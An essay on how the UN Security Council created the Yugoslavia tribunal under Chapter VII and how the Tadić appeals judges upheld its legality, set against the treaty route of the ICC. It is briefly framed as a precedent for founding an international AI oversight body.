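# Council-created tribunals and the treaty-based International Criminal Court: the Tadić ruling and the legal basis of an AI oversight body

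## The two legal routes and the choice made for Yugoslavia in 1993

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) was a court in The Hague that tried individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide in the wars that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia. The UN Security Council created it by resolution in May 1993, while those wars were still going on, and it closed at the end of 2017. In 1995 its appeals judges ruled, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, that the Council had the power to create the tribunal. The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries the same crimes, but states founded it by treaty. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, an online reference work, they adopted that treaty, the Rome Statute, on 17 July 1998, and it entered into force on 1 July 2002.

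Any international body needs a legal basis, meaning an act by which states give it authority. The choice of act largely determines whom the body binds, who pays for it and who can end it. Governments that wanted an AI oversight body, an international institution to set or verify limits on the development or use of advanced AI, would have to make the same choice. The courts are a useful precedent because states have created them by both routes, and long enough ago to see how each turned out.

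### What the Charter allows the Security Council to do

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25 they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. States give this consent when they join the UN, so the Council's fifteen members can bind the rest without asking for it again.

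The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. Before it can use them, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then recommend or decide on measures to maintain or restore peace. Article 41 covers measures without armed force, such as cutting economic relations, transport and communications, or breaking off diplomatic relations. A criminal court is not among the listed examples, but the words "may include" before them leave room for other measures. Article 42 covers force by air, sea or land when the Council considers that peaceful measures would be or have proved inadequate.

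Two other provisions affect whether the Council can create a court. Article 29 lets it set up subsidiary organs, which are bodies that help it carry out its own functions. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Criminal justice is a core domestic matter, so the Council's power to create a tribunal depends largely on whether the tribunal counts as an enforcement measure.

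On non-procedural matters, the Council needs nine votes in favour, including what Article 27 calls "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A "no" from any of the five therefore defeats a resolution. The United Nations' *Voting System* page explains that a permanent member with doubts can also abstain, and that the resolution then passes if it has nine votes in favour. It is therefore interesting when a permanent member with serious objections votes in favour, since it could have abstained.

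Not every paragraph of a Security Council resolution is legally binding. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (Security Council Report, 2008) traces how the Council's drafting changed. The Council first used the phrase "acting under Chapter VII" in 1968, in a resolution on Southern Rhodesia; before that, readers had to infer the legal basis from the context. In 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, advised that the Council can impose binding duties without relying on Chapter VII, though some governments continued to dispute this. By 2008 there was something like a recommended formula for a resolution meant to bind: a finding of a threat to the peace, the words "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides" in the paragraphs that impose duties. A paragraph in which the Council only "urges" states to act creates no obligation.

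Security Council Report also pointed to Article 103, under which a member's Charter duties prevail over its duties under any other treaty. A government therefore cannot use an extradition agreement, for example, as a reason to ignore a binding Council decision. It was less certain whether the Council could bind states outside the UN, which mattered in 1993 because Switzerland was not yet a member.

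### How a treaty binds

Both routes rest on the consent of states. A state that joins an ordinary treaty consents to a text it has read, whereas UN members have agreed in advance, through the Charter, to Council decisions they cannot foresee.

Governments usually begin a large treaty by negotiating a text and adopting it, often at a conference. States then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing shows that a state intends to join but does not yet bind it to the terms. States formally consent by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries the government can do only after the legislature approves. The treaty enters into force when it meets its own conditions, typically a set number of ratifications. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules on treaties, defines a "contracting State" as one that has consented to be bound, whether or not the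 treaty is in force. A "party" is a state that has consented and for which the treaty is in force. A state that is not a party is a "third State".

Under Article 34 of the Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. Article 35 requires that the parties intend to create the obligation and that the third state expressly accept it in writing (United Nations, 1980). This is a hard limit for a criminal court, because the state whose police and archives the prosecutor needs may have the most reason to stay out of the treaty.

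### From Resolution 808 to Resolution 827

By the winter of 1992–93, the UN Security Council had passed a series of resolutions condemning atrocities in the former Yugoslavia, and a Commission of Experts, set up at its request, was collecting evidence. On 22 February 1993, in *Security Council resolution 808 (1993)*, the Council determined that the situation was a threat to international peace and security and decided to establish an international tribunal. The resolution did not specify how to create the tribunal and mentioned neither Chapter VII nor a treaty. The Council asked the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, for a report with specific proposals, if possible within 60 days.

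Boutros-Ghali took 70 days to deliver his report. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1993), dated 3 May, drew on proposals from jurists in France and Italy and from a European security conference, and on comments from 29 member states, including Yugoslavia. He first acknowledged the case for a treaty, which he wrote was the approach that one would follow "in the normal course of events". Negotiation would allow states to examine every issue in detail, and each state could exercise its sovereign will, including by choosing not to join.

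Boutros-Ghali rejected a treaty for two reasons. Drafting one and gathering enough ratifications would take considerable time, and the states whose participation mattered most might never ratify. The second reason is stronger. Governments in a hurry can shorten the delay, but a state that wishes to protect its own generals can still decline to sign, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. The Guide to Humanitarian Law goes further than Boutros-Ghali and calls a treaty "not possible" in 1993, because it would have needed consent and ratification. That is an overstatement, since states could have concluded a treaty, though it might not have bound the ones that mattered most.

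The Council founded the tribunal 92 days after deciding to create one, while the Rome Statute took almost four years just to go from adoption to entry into force. The comparison is somewhat unfair to treaties, since the Rome Statute set up a permanent court with a much wider remit than one region's wars. A short convention on Yugoslavia alone might have taken less time, though it seems unlikely to have taken as little as three months.

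Some governments had suggested a compromise in which the General Assembly, the more representative organ, would help draft or review the tribunal's statute. Boutros-Ghali rejected this as incompatible with the urgency the Council had expressed. The Assembly would still have a role in choosing the judges and approving the funding.

His positive case ran in steps:

1. The Council had already found that the widespread violations of humanitarian law were a threat to the peace.
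2. It had also stated its conviction that a tribunal would help to end the crimes and restore peace.
3. A tribunal was therefore a measure to maintain or restore peace, which is what Chapter VII is for.
4. As a Chapter VII measure it would take effect at once, and every state would have a binding duty to carry it out.

As precedent, he cited Resolution 687 of 1991, on Iraq and Kuwait, after which the Council had set up subsidiary organs for various purposes under Chapter VII. The new tribunal would also be a subsidiary organ under Article 29, "but one of a judicial nature", and the Council would have no authority over its judicial work. The Council would not be making law, because the judges would apply only rules that were already, beyond any doubt, part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular convention.

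The third step is the weakest. Nobody seriously disputed that the killing in Bosnia threatened the peace, but it was much less clear whether putting people on trial is a way of restoring peace in the sense the Charter's drafters had in mind. The Iraqi precedent gave limited support, since none of those organs had been a criminal court. Boutros-Ghali relied on Chapter VII as a whole and cited Article 29 for the form of the body, but his chapter on the legal basis did not identify which article of Chapter VII supplied the power, so the Tadić judges had to do that themselves.

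On 25 May 1993 the UN Security Council, in *Security Council resolution 827 (1993)*, approved the Secretary-General's report and established the tribunal, adopting his draft statute without changing a word. The resolution contains all three elements of the later drafting formula: the finding of a continuing threat to the peace, the words "Acting under Chapter VII", and a series of paragraphs opening with "Decides". Spain's representative, Juan Antonio Yáñez-Barnuevo, admitted that the text could have been better, but said his government preferred to leave it intact because prolonged discussion might have prevented the prompt action that peace required.

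### Votes in favour, with reservations

The Council met at 9.25 in the evening, voted almost at once and then heard speeches, all in less than an hour and a half. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand Two Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1993) shows fifteen votes in favour and none against, although there was less agreement in the speeches. Every permanent member except China had sponsored the draft.

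China's representative, Li Zhaoxing, told the Council that his government's vote was a political position, not an endorsement of the legal approach. China had consistently held that states should found an international tribunal by treaty, to give it a solid legal foundation and avoid a precedent for abusing Chapter VII. Li considered the statute in effect a treaty. Because it dealt with complicated legal and financial questions and gave the tribunal precedence over national courts, he argued, it should take effect only after sovereign states had negotiated it and their legislatures had ratified it. Imposing it by resolution, he said, went against the principle of state judicial sovereignty. He insisted that the tribunal could only be an ad hoc arrangement and must not serve as a precedent.

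Boutros-Ghali's report provides the basis for a reply. States had already consented, through Article 25 of the Charter, to binding decisions of this kind, and the Charter's protection for domestic matters does not block enforcement measures. But that reply works only if a court is an enforcement measure, which China doubted. The two sides disagreed about how much states had consented to in the Charter.

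Brazil's objection was narrower and more careful than China's. Its representative, Ronaldo Sardenberg, said that proposals for a tribunal founded by the Council had raised legal difficulties, many of which had not been resolved to his government's satisfaction. Brazil would have preferred a convention and wanted the General Assembly to consider the matter. It voted for the resolution only because the crimes were exceptionally grave. Unlike China, Brazil said that the unresolved questions should not limit the tribunal's work but did limit what anyone could conclude from the resolution about the Council's powers in general.

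Even governments that were content with the result called it an exception. Sir David Hannay, for the United Kingdom, described the tribunal as an exceptional step for exceptional circumstances, and Venezuela's Diego Arria said his country could accept parts of the statute only because the action was exceptional. Japan's representative thought the legal study could have been more extensive on several points, including the principle that there is no crime without a prior law.

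These reservations had almost no legal effect, because a vote in favour counts whatever reservations accompany it. The Council needed only nine of its fifteen votes and could have adopted the resolution without Brazil's. China could have vetoed it, or abstained, which would have let it pass while registering the objection more strongly. China's vote in favour suggests that its government cared more about being seen to act on Bosnia than about the legal point, at least that evening. As an attempt to contain the precedent, the reservations failed quickly. On 8 November 1994, less than eighteen months later, the Council created a second tribunal in the same way, for Rwanda.

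### Four measures for comparing the routes

Speakers in the debate of 25 May also raised, in scattered remarks, most of the questions that matter about a body founded by either route, which concern its reach, cost, durability and legality.

Reach means which states and persons a body can lawfully bind, and how well it gets them to comply. On paper, the tribunal's reach was as wide as possible. The Council decided in paragraph 4 of Resolution 827 that all states must cooperate fully and change their domestic law where necessary. France's representative, Jean-Bernard Mérimée, cited Article 25 and said explicitly that the resolution bound all states. Boutros-Ghali had gone further, writing that an order to hand over a suspect would count as applying a Chapter VII enforcement measure.

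Yet governments began to limit the duty to cooperate on the night they created it. Under the statute, the tribunal could ask a national court to give up a case. Yuli Vorontsov, speaking for Russia, a sponsor of the resolution, said that a state had only to give such a request very serious consideration and could refuse it with reasons. Sardenberg promised Brazil's cooperation in strict accordance with Brazilian legislation, including its Supreme Court's control over extradition. Madeleine Albright, for the United States, conceded that suspects might escape arrest by hiding in Serbia or in parts of Bosnia and Croatia, but said they would then be prisoners within their own land. The duty bound every state, but the tribunal had no police of its own, and governments would vary in their willingness to cooperate.

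The two routes differ in who pays for the court. Members of a treaty-based court normally fund it themselves. The statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal put its expenses on the regular UN budget, which all members fund under Article 17 of the Charter, in shares that the General Assembly sets. The Assembly had no part in drafting the statute, because there was no time, yet the tribunal depended on it for money. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and budgetary questions there need a two-thirds majority. Hannay reminded the Council that the Assembly would have to make the allocations and that its committees would scrutinise them very carefully. Cape Verde's representative, José Luís Barbosa, expected financial problems that would not be easy to solve. The Council also urged states to contribute funds, equipment and staff, but did not require them to.

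Durability means how well a body survives changes in the interests of the states that founded it, fund it or oppose it. The Council meant the Yugoslavia tribunal to be short-lived. Boutros-Ghali's report tied the tribunal's life to the restoration of peace in the region and to later Council decisions, and the Council kept the power to set the closing date for the crimes the tribunal could try. Terence O'Brien of New Zealand said the tribunal should work until it had discharged its mandate or the Council decided to end it. The judges were independent in deciding cases, but their court depended completely on the Council for its existence. Under such an arrangement, a permanent member that wants the body to continue can veto a resolution to close it, and one that opposes the body can veto a resolution it needs.

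Legality, finally, concerns whether the founders had the power to create the body in the way they did. For a treaty-based court, this is usually easy to answer with respect to its members, since they agreed to it. China and Brazil voted for the Yugoslavia tribunal but recorded doubts about whether the Council had the power to create it. Those doubts might never have been tested in court, because the Charter has no express procedure for a state to ask a court to annul a Council decision. But a defendant can argue that the court has no right to try him, and Tadić, the first man to stand trial before the tribunal, did so.

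## The Tadić decision: why the judges held the tribunal lawful

### How the case reached The Hague

The tribunal's prosecutor accused Duško Tadić of crimes in Prijedor, a region of Bosnia, in the summer of 1992. The charges included repeatedly beating and torturing inmates of a prison camp, according to Hager-DeMyer's *Prosecutor v. Tadić*, a short case brief for law students. German authorities arrested him in Germany. Hager-DeMyer writes that he was only visiting, but the tribunal's trial judges, who are the better authority, wrote that he was living there.

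Germany was already investigating Tadić when the tribunal's prosecutor asked to take the case over. Under Article 9 of the tribunal's statute, national courts and the tribunal could both try crimes from the Yugoslav wars, but the tribunal had "primacy", so it could ask a national court to give up a case at any stage. On 8 November 1994, a trial chamber approved such a request to Germany. The chamber only had to find that the case raised questions that might affect other investigations or prosecutions in The Hague, not that Germany was handling it badly. After that finding, the appeals judges later explained in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), the request "followed automatically". Germany agreed and surrendered Tadić, as the Charter and the statute obliged it to do.

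On 23 June 1995 Tadić's lawyers asked the judges to dismiss all the charges. They gave three grounds, which they repeated on appeal: the Security Council had founded the tribunal unlawfully, the Council had no right to place it above national courts, and the alleged crimes fell outside the tribunal's statute. The third ground led to a well-known ruling on the law of war in internal conflicts, which has no bearing on how states may found a court.

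Tadić's lawyers argued that the tribunal could be lawfully founded only by a treaty or an amendment to the UN Charter. They said that nobody had imagined such a court before 1993, that the General Assembly had no part in creating it, and that the Council had not created one for other wars with similar crimes. They also argued that the Council had no power to make individuals criminally liable and that no political body could create an impartial court. Some of these arguments resemble what China and Brazil had told the Council in 1993, though Tadić's liberty now depended on the outcome.

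### Why the Trial Chamber declined to rule

In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion on Jurisdiction* (1995), issued on 10 August, Judges McDonald, Stephen and Vohrah rejected the objections to primacy and to the list of crimes, but held that they had no competence to consider whether the Council had created the tribunal lawfully.

The judges defined jurisdiction narrowly, as the power to decide whether an alleged crime happened at the right time and place and was of the right kind. They thought that whether the Council had been entitled to create the court was a different sort of question. The tribunal was a criminal court with few powers, and its statute confined it to prosecuting serious violations of international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armies and armed groups may fight. The judges saw no sign that the Council had meant them to question "the legality of the law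 which established it".

The trial judges also relied on two opinions of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In its 1962 opinion on UN expenses, the ICJ noted that the Charter's drafters had considered and rejected giving it the power to decide whether acts of UN organs were valid. In its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, it wrote that it had no powers of judicial review over those organs' decisions. The trial judges saw no basis for a criminal tribunal to review the Council if the UN's principal court could not.

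In any case, the judges held, only the Council could decide whether events in Yugoslavia amounted to an emergency and whether a court would help to restore peace, because these were political questions. They borrowed the test from *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 US Supreme Court case, under which courts stay out of questions that the constitution assigns to another branch of government or that no legal standard can settle.

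The judges decided that they lacked the competence to review the Council's decision, but they gave their opinion anyway, because people need to see a criminal tribunal as legitimate. They found the challenges to the decision without merit, and a press release that the ICTY (1995) issued the same day reported both conclusions. In the judges' view, the Council had not acted arbitrarily. It had reached its decision in stages over about seven months, and it had confined the tribunal to well-established crimes rather than inventing an irrational one, such as the defence's example of having white hair.

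The judges accepted that a Council decision taken arbitrarily or for an ulterior purpose would exceed the powers that states had delegated to the Council, but they did not accept that any court could rule that it had done so. It was also suggested in argument that the Council might abolish the tribunal in the middle of its work for purely political reasons. The judges had no doubt that it could, but replied that national legislatures can abolish courts too, and nobody concludes from this that those courts lacked a basis in law.

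### Incidental jurisdiction

Tadić appealed, and five judges, with Antonio Cassese presiding, heard the case on 7 and 8 September. They first had to decide whether they could rule on the appeal. The statute gave a right of appeal to the prosecutor and to people the tribunal had convicted. The judges' own rules of procedure also let a defendant appeal before trial, but only if he had lost an objection to jurisdiction. If the trial judges were right that the lawfulness of the tribunal's founding was not a question of jurisdiction, Tadić could not appeal on that ground before his trial.

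The appeals judges answered in paragraph 6 that Tadić's objections all concerned whether the tribunal had the legal capacity to try him, and that it made no sense to find this out at the end of a long and expensive trial. Sidhwa (1995), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sidhwa on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal*, looked more closely at the rule that allowed the appeal, since a court cannot normally give itself the power to hear appeals. He concluded that the rule filled a gap in the statute and was fair to the accused.

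In paragraphs 10 to 12, the ICTY's appeals judges replaced the trial judges' definition of jurisdiction. They wrote that jurisdiction is a legal power to decide cases with authority, not only a list of the cases a court may hear, and so it must be legitimate. A tribunal without a valid foundation would have no power over any crime, place or person. In a national system, one court might try a case while another decided whether the first was properly set up. International law does not divide the work between courts in this way, so a defendant in The Hague could not take the question to another court.

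The trial judges had said that the tribunal was limited to the powers the Council meant to give it. The appeals judges called these its primary jurisdiction, the power to try serious violations of humanitarian law. They held that every court also has incidental jurisdiction, an inherent power to decide the questions it must settle before it can hear a case. A major part of this is the power to decide on its own jurisdiction, which lawyers often call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Whether a court's founders can restrict this power is controversial, but they would have to do so expressly, and the tribunal's statute contained no such restriction.

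The judges cited the ICJ's 1954 opinion on the UN Administrative Tribunal to show that a subsidiary organ could have such a power. The General Assembly had created that tribunal to hear disputes between the UN and its staff, yet the tribunal's judgments bound the Assembly, because the Assembly had intended to create a real court. The Council had likewise meant to create a tribunal in 1993, so it could not expect that tribunal to work like a committee.

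The trial judges had also relied on the ICJ's statement in the Namibia case that it had no powers of review, but they overlooked what came next. The ICJ immediately went on to consider objections to the validity of the UN resolutions in question, because it had to do so before it could work out their legal consequences. The appeals judges claimed to be doing no more than that. They would examine the Council's decision only to find out whether they could try Tadić, not to supervise the Council. They added, in paragraph 21, that the wider the Council's discretion, the less there is for a court to examine. But they said some scope for review always remains, particularly where a decision might plainly contradict the Charter's purposes and principles.

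The appeals judges' position is more convincing than the trial judges', which would let a court imprison a man without having to explain its legal authority to do so. Even so, the distinction between reviewing a resolution and examining it incidentally can look slight, since a finding of illegality would have left the tribunal unable to try anyone.

The appeals judges dealt with the "political question" objection in only three paragraphs, 23 to 25. They described it as a remnant of very old arbitration treaties, in which states excluded matters of sovereignty and national honour, and noted that the ICJ had consistently refused to let it block a case. Most interpretations of the Charter have some political significance, as the ICJ had observed in a 1962 opinion, but interpreting a treaty is still a job for judges. The trial judges had cited the same opinion as an argument against review.

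### Where the Council found the power

The judges sat on a court that the Council had created two years earlier, but they held that law binds the Council even when it acts under Chapter VII. They established this before looking for the Council's power to create the tribunal. States founded the UN by a treaty, the Charter, and made the Council one of its organs, so the Council cannot have more power than the Charter gives it. In paragraph 28 the judges rejected the idea that the Council was *legibus solutus*, or above the law. They relied on Article 24(2) of the Charter, which requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles and refers to the specific powers laid down in particular chapters.

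The judges then applied the principle very lightly. Of the situations that allow the Council to use Chapter VII, they considered an "act of aggression" more suited to legal definition and a "threat to the peace" more of a political concept. A finding of such a threat must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles, but the judges saw no need to work out what this would exclude. Fighting had been going on in Yugoslavia long before the Council created the tribunal. If the war was international, it was literally a breach of the peace. If it was a civil war, UN members had long accepted that the Council could treat one as a threat to the peace, as it had in the Congo in the early 1960s and more recently in Liberia and Somalia.

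Tadić had also dropped the point on appeal. His lawyers had argued before the trial judges that no emergency justified the Council's action. In their appeal brief of 25 August, they no longer disputed that the Council could decide whether there was a threat to the peace, or that there was one. They attacked only the measure it had chosen. This was probably a sensible concession while the war was still going on, but it makes the decision weak authority on Article 39, because the judges held that limits exist in a case where neither side claimed that the Council had crossed them. They did not have to decide what a court should do if the Council found a threat to the peace where there was no fighting.

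The judges next had to decide which article of Chapter VII allowed the Council to create a tribunal, since neither Resolution 827 nor Boutros-Ghali's report had named one. They looked for a specific article, rather than relying on a general power to restore peace under Chapter VII as a whole, because Article 39 refers to measures taken "in accordance with Articles 41 and 42". They ruled out Article 42, which concerns armed force. Article 40 covers provisional measures, which hold a situation in place without affecting anyone's rights. The judges thought these closer to emergency policing than to a court dispensing justice, so Article 41 was the remaining option.

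Tadić's lawyers had two objections to using Article 41 as the tribunal's legal basis. First, the article's examples are economic and diplomatic measures, and none resembles a court. Second, the examples are all things that states do, whereas the tribunal was an institution of the UN itself. The judges answered the first objection by saying that the examples are only illustrations and that the article requires only that a measure not involve force, which they called "a negative definition" (paragraph 35).

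The judges' answer on institutions was more elaborate. The first sentence of Article 41 lets the Council decide what measures to use, and adds that it "may call upon" members to apply "such measures". The judges read the first half as covering measures of any kind and the second as covering only those that states carry out. They took the article's list of examples to refer to the second half, partly because the list begins with "These" and not "Those", which is weak evidence. A critic could also object that "such measures" seems to mean all the measures mentioned in the first half. But the article says that the Council *may* call upon members, so it does not have to, and this is probably enough to support the judges' conclusion.

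In paragraph 36, the judges also argued that if the UN can act through its members, it can surely act directly when it has the resources, and that action by states is only second best. This is persuasive about who may carry out a measure, but it does not show that a court is the right kind of measure. For that, the judges relied on the open wording of Article 41 of the UN Charter.

On this reading, Article 41 rules out only armed force, and almost any institution could qualify. The main restraint is Article 39's requirement that a measure serve to maintain or restore peace. Sidhwa was the only appeals judge who tried to say when a measure would fail that requirement. He wrote that the Yugoslavia tribunal fell squarely under Article 41 because its purpose, duration and territory were all limited. If the Council had instead created a court with general jurisdiction over international crimes,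 he thought there would "perhaps" have been a valid objection that it had no connection with peace in the former Yugoslavia. This was one judge's aside about a hypothetical court, but none of the other opinions contains a clearer limit.

Sidhwa also argued that, under Article 42, the Council could have ordered military action and called for courts martial to try offenders, including senior officers. He reasoned that it could therefore also set up an independent tribunal for the same crimes in the same territory.

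The defence also argued that the Council could not pass on judicial powers it did not have. The judges replied that the Council had used a court as an instrument for its own task of keeping the peace, and had not delegated any of its functions. They gave two examples in paragraph 38. The General Assembly has no military powers, yet it set up the United Nations Emergency Force in the Middle East in 1956. It also created the Administrative Tribunal despite having no judicial powers, and in 1954 the ICJ had rejected practically the same objection to that tribunal.

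The 1954 opinion supports the general principle better than it supports this tribunal. The ICJ reasoned that the Assembly was using its existing Charter power to regulate relations with UN staff. A court for an organisation's employment disputes has much less power than one that can send people to prison.

Finally, the lawyers argued that the tribunal had not brought peace and could not bring it. The first part was hard to deny in October 1995, and the judges themselves wrote that the fighting continued. They replied in paragraph 39 that the lawfulness of a measure does not depend on whether it later works. Article 39 leaves the choice of means to the Council because choosing requires political judgment about complex and changing situations, and the tribunal was only one of many measures the Council had tried. The judges must be right about this, since otherwise economic sanctions would become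 unlawful whenever they failed. But they did not ask what reason the Council had, at the time, for thinking that trials would help. They therefore did not really test the weakest step in Boutros-Ghali's case, that prosecuting people is a way of restoring peace. On this point the appeals judges came close to the trial judges, who had left the same question to the Council.

The appeals judges let the trial judges' answers to several other objections stand, and Sidhwa addressed some of these objections himself. One was that the Council had created tribunals for two wars and ignored others, and he replied that legislatures are not always consistent either. Another was that the Council can act only against states. He replied that it has implied powers to do what its functions require, a doctrine the ICJ had accepted for international organisations since 1949. He also recalled the Nuremberg judges'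 remark that men, not abstract entities, commit international crimes.

### What "established by law" means

The defence lawyers had another argument, which Sidhwa considered more forceful. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty of 1966, entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to "a competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European and American conventions on human rights contain similar guarantees. The defence called Resolution 827, which created the tribunal, a "mere executive order", and a tribunal created by such an order did not seem to be "established by law".

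In paragraph 42 the judges held that this principle obliges states to organise their own criminal courts properly, and does not apply directly to an international court. They held that an international court must still be "established by law" in some sense, because otherwise a group of governments could set one up at whim. They then considered three possible meanings of the phrase.

One reading of "established by law" is that a legislature must create the court. European human rights bodies had favoured this reading in cases such as *Zand v. Austria*, so that courts in a democracy would not depend on the executive's discretion. The judges answered that it does not apply to the UN, because the UN does not clearly divide executive, legislative and judicial functions and has no parliament that can make laws for the world.

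Another possible meaning is that the founding body needs only some power to make binding decisions and does not have to be a parliament. The Council has such a power under Chapter VII and Article 25. Tadić's lawyers argued that the UN still had to amend its Charter before it could create a criminal court. The judges disagreed, because the UN's lack of a legislature does not stop the Council from using a power the Charter already gives it. Their reasoning is sound if they were right about Article 41, but it adds nothing to what they said about that article.

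In paragraph 45, the judges preferred to read the requirement as meaning that a court must be founded in accordance with the rule of law. A competent organ must create it by the proper legal procedures, and it must give defendants a fair trial. The judges drew support from the drafting of the Covenant. In 1949 Lebanon and Chile proposed to require courts "pre-established" by law, which would have prevented all tribunals created after the event. The delegate from the Philippines objected that no country could then reorganise its courts, and that defendants could have made the same complaint about Nuremberg. Both proposals failed. The judges also noted that the UN Human Rights Committee had not ruled out special courts as such, and had looked instead at whether they gave defendants a fair trial. The tribunal's statute passed this test, since Article 21 copies the Covenant's fair-trial guarantees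 almost word for word.

This reading shifts attention from who created a court to how it treats defendants. It protects a defendant from a sham tribunal better than a rule requiring parliaments to create courts would, but it is a weaker answer to Tadić's complaint. He did not claim that the procedures were unfair, and whether the Council was a "competent organ" still depended on Article 41. The judges also quoted the American Convention without addressing its different wording, which requires a tribunal "previously established by law". A court founded in 1993 to try crimes from 1992 might well have failed that test, although the Convention did not bind the UN or the states at war.

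The Appeals Chamber said in 1995 that the UN has no legislature, but in a 2006 decision in the case of Momčilo Krajišnik it recalled that the Council had adopted the tribunal's statute "acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a legislator". The 2006 passage appears in *Functions and powers*, part of a collection of case-law extracts kept by the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the tribunal's remaining work. The two statements are compatible if "legislator" means only a body that makes binding rules, but the Council is made up of fifteen governments and is not the kind of elected parliament meant in the European cases.

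### Primacy over national courts

Tadić also objected that the tribunal had no right to take his case away from Germany. He argued in his appeal brief that the tribunal should have stood aside while the German courts were trying him diligently. The judges pointed out that the German case had not gone beyond an investigation. The diligence of the German courts was also irrelevant, because Article 9 of the statute allowed the tribunal to ask for a case at any stage. Diligence matters under Article 10, which allows the tribunal to retry someone if, for example, a national court tried him merely to shield him.

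A larger objection about sovereignty lay behind this. The trial judges had refused to hear it from Tadić because, they said, only a state may complain of a violation of its sovereignty. They had followed an Israeli court in the case of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, and there was similar legal authority from the United States. The appeals judges reversed them, holding in paragraph 55 that a man whose liberty is at stake must be able to use every defence that international law offers, including one based on the rights of a state.

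Tadić was entitled to raise the sovereignty objection, but the judges rejected it. Article 2(7) of the Charter protects states' domestic affairs but does not block enforcement measures, and the judges had already found that the tribunal was such a measure. The two states most closely concerned had not objected. Bosnia, where the alleged crimes took place, had passed a decree in April 1995 on handing cases over to the tribunal, and Germany had surrendered Tadić. The judges added that such crimes concern all states, and that it would be "a travesty of law" to let sovereignty prevail over human rights.

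The finding on Article 2(7) depends on the finding on Article 41 and is only as strong. The consent of Bosnia and Germany is a good answer on the facts of this case, but it means the judges never faced the hardest case, in which a government refuses to hand over one of its own citizens and denies that the tribunal has any authority over it. Their broader reasoning would cover that case too, because they held that the Council's measures are mandatory for all member states.

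The judges also wrote that sovereignty had lately "suffered progressive erosion", though they may not have needed this argument. Kreća, in *The Principle of Sovereignty and International Criminal Tribunals*, starts from the view that sovereignty is independence within the norms of international law rather than absolute. On that view, the dispute is about what states agreed to in the Charter, and modern attitudes to sovereignty matter less.

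In paragraph 58 the judges reasoned that, unless the tribunal had primacy over national courts, national authorities could charge an international crime as an ordinary one, hold a trial designed to protect the accused, or fail to pursue the case properly. Any of these would defeat the purpose of having an international court. The judges also noted in the statute's favour that it limited primacy to defined situations.

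Lastly, the judges considered *jus de non evocando*, which Tadić's lawyers took to mean that only his own national courts could try him. The lawyers cited seven constitutions, including Belgium's and Venezuela's. The judges found that the relevant provisions required only that nobody be taken from the judge assigned to him by law. The principle was meant to stop governments from creating special courts to try political offences in times of unrest without a fair trial, so a tribunal that guaranteed a fair trial did not breach it. The appeals judges also adopted the trial judges' answer that the tribunal did involve some surrender of sovereignty, but that states had agreed to this when they adopted the Charter.

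### Judges ruling on their own court

According to the headnote in vLex's *Chapter VII. Decisions and Advisory Opinions of International Tribunals*, the five appeals judges held unanimously that the Council was entitled to create the tribunal, and only Judge Li dissented on whether they could consider the question. Abi-Saab (1995), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Abi-Saab on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal*, fully endorsed the decision's reasoning on the tribunal's founding and accepted its position on primacy. Deschênes (1995), in *Separate Declaration of Judge J. Deschênes on the Defence Motion*, agreed with the conclusions and complained only that the tribunal had issued its decision in English without a French text.

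The judges were unanimous in rejecting this challenge, but not in their reasons. Li agreed that the appeal should fail, but wrote in a separate opinion published with the decision (ICTY, 1995) that his colleagues should have dismissed this ground without examining the tribunal's legality. In effect, only four of the five judges found that the Council had the power to create the tribunal.

Li gave two reasons why the tribunal should not have reviewed the Council's decision. First, the statute empowered the tribunal only to prosecute, and nothing in the Charter allowed it to review the Council, so the review was itself unlawful. Second, judges, "trained only in law", were ignorant of the international politics on which the decision depended. The argument from the statute would also bar the tribunal from deciding on its own jurisdiction, a power the statute does not mention either but which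 Li accepted it had. His point about competence is stronger, and the majority partly conceded it by leaving the choice of measures to the Council.

In 2025, the legal scholars Škulić and Škundrić made a harsher criticism, arguing that the Council had founded the tribunal unlawfully and that a criminal court cannot certify its own creation as lawful. Li also denied that the tribunal could judge its own founding, but he would have let the Council's decision stand.

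The complaint about self-certification has some merit. If the appeals judges had ruled against the Council, they would have declared that their own court had no authority and had to release the first man it was about to try. Sidhwa admitted that people might not regard even an appeal within the tribunal as strictly impartial on this question, but he insisted that the judges must decide it fearlessly. He would not say what they would do if they found a serious flaw. He suggested that they might declare the flaw and leave the Council to correct it, or carry on as an ad hoc tribunal until the UN came to their aid. If they carried on, they would be trying people after finding that they had no right to do so.

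The best reply is that Tadić had no other realistic way to challenge the tribunal's legality. An individual cannot bring a case to the ICJ. The Council or the General Assembly could have asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion on the tribunal, but neither did. Sidhwa thought a defendant's right to take his objections to the Council "far too remote, if not non-existent". The trial judges declined to rule on whether their court was lawful but were still prepared to try Tadić, so they treated it as lawful without giving reasons. Outsiders can at least check a published argument.

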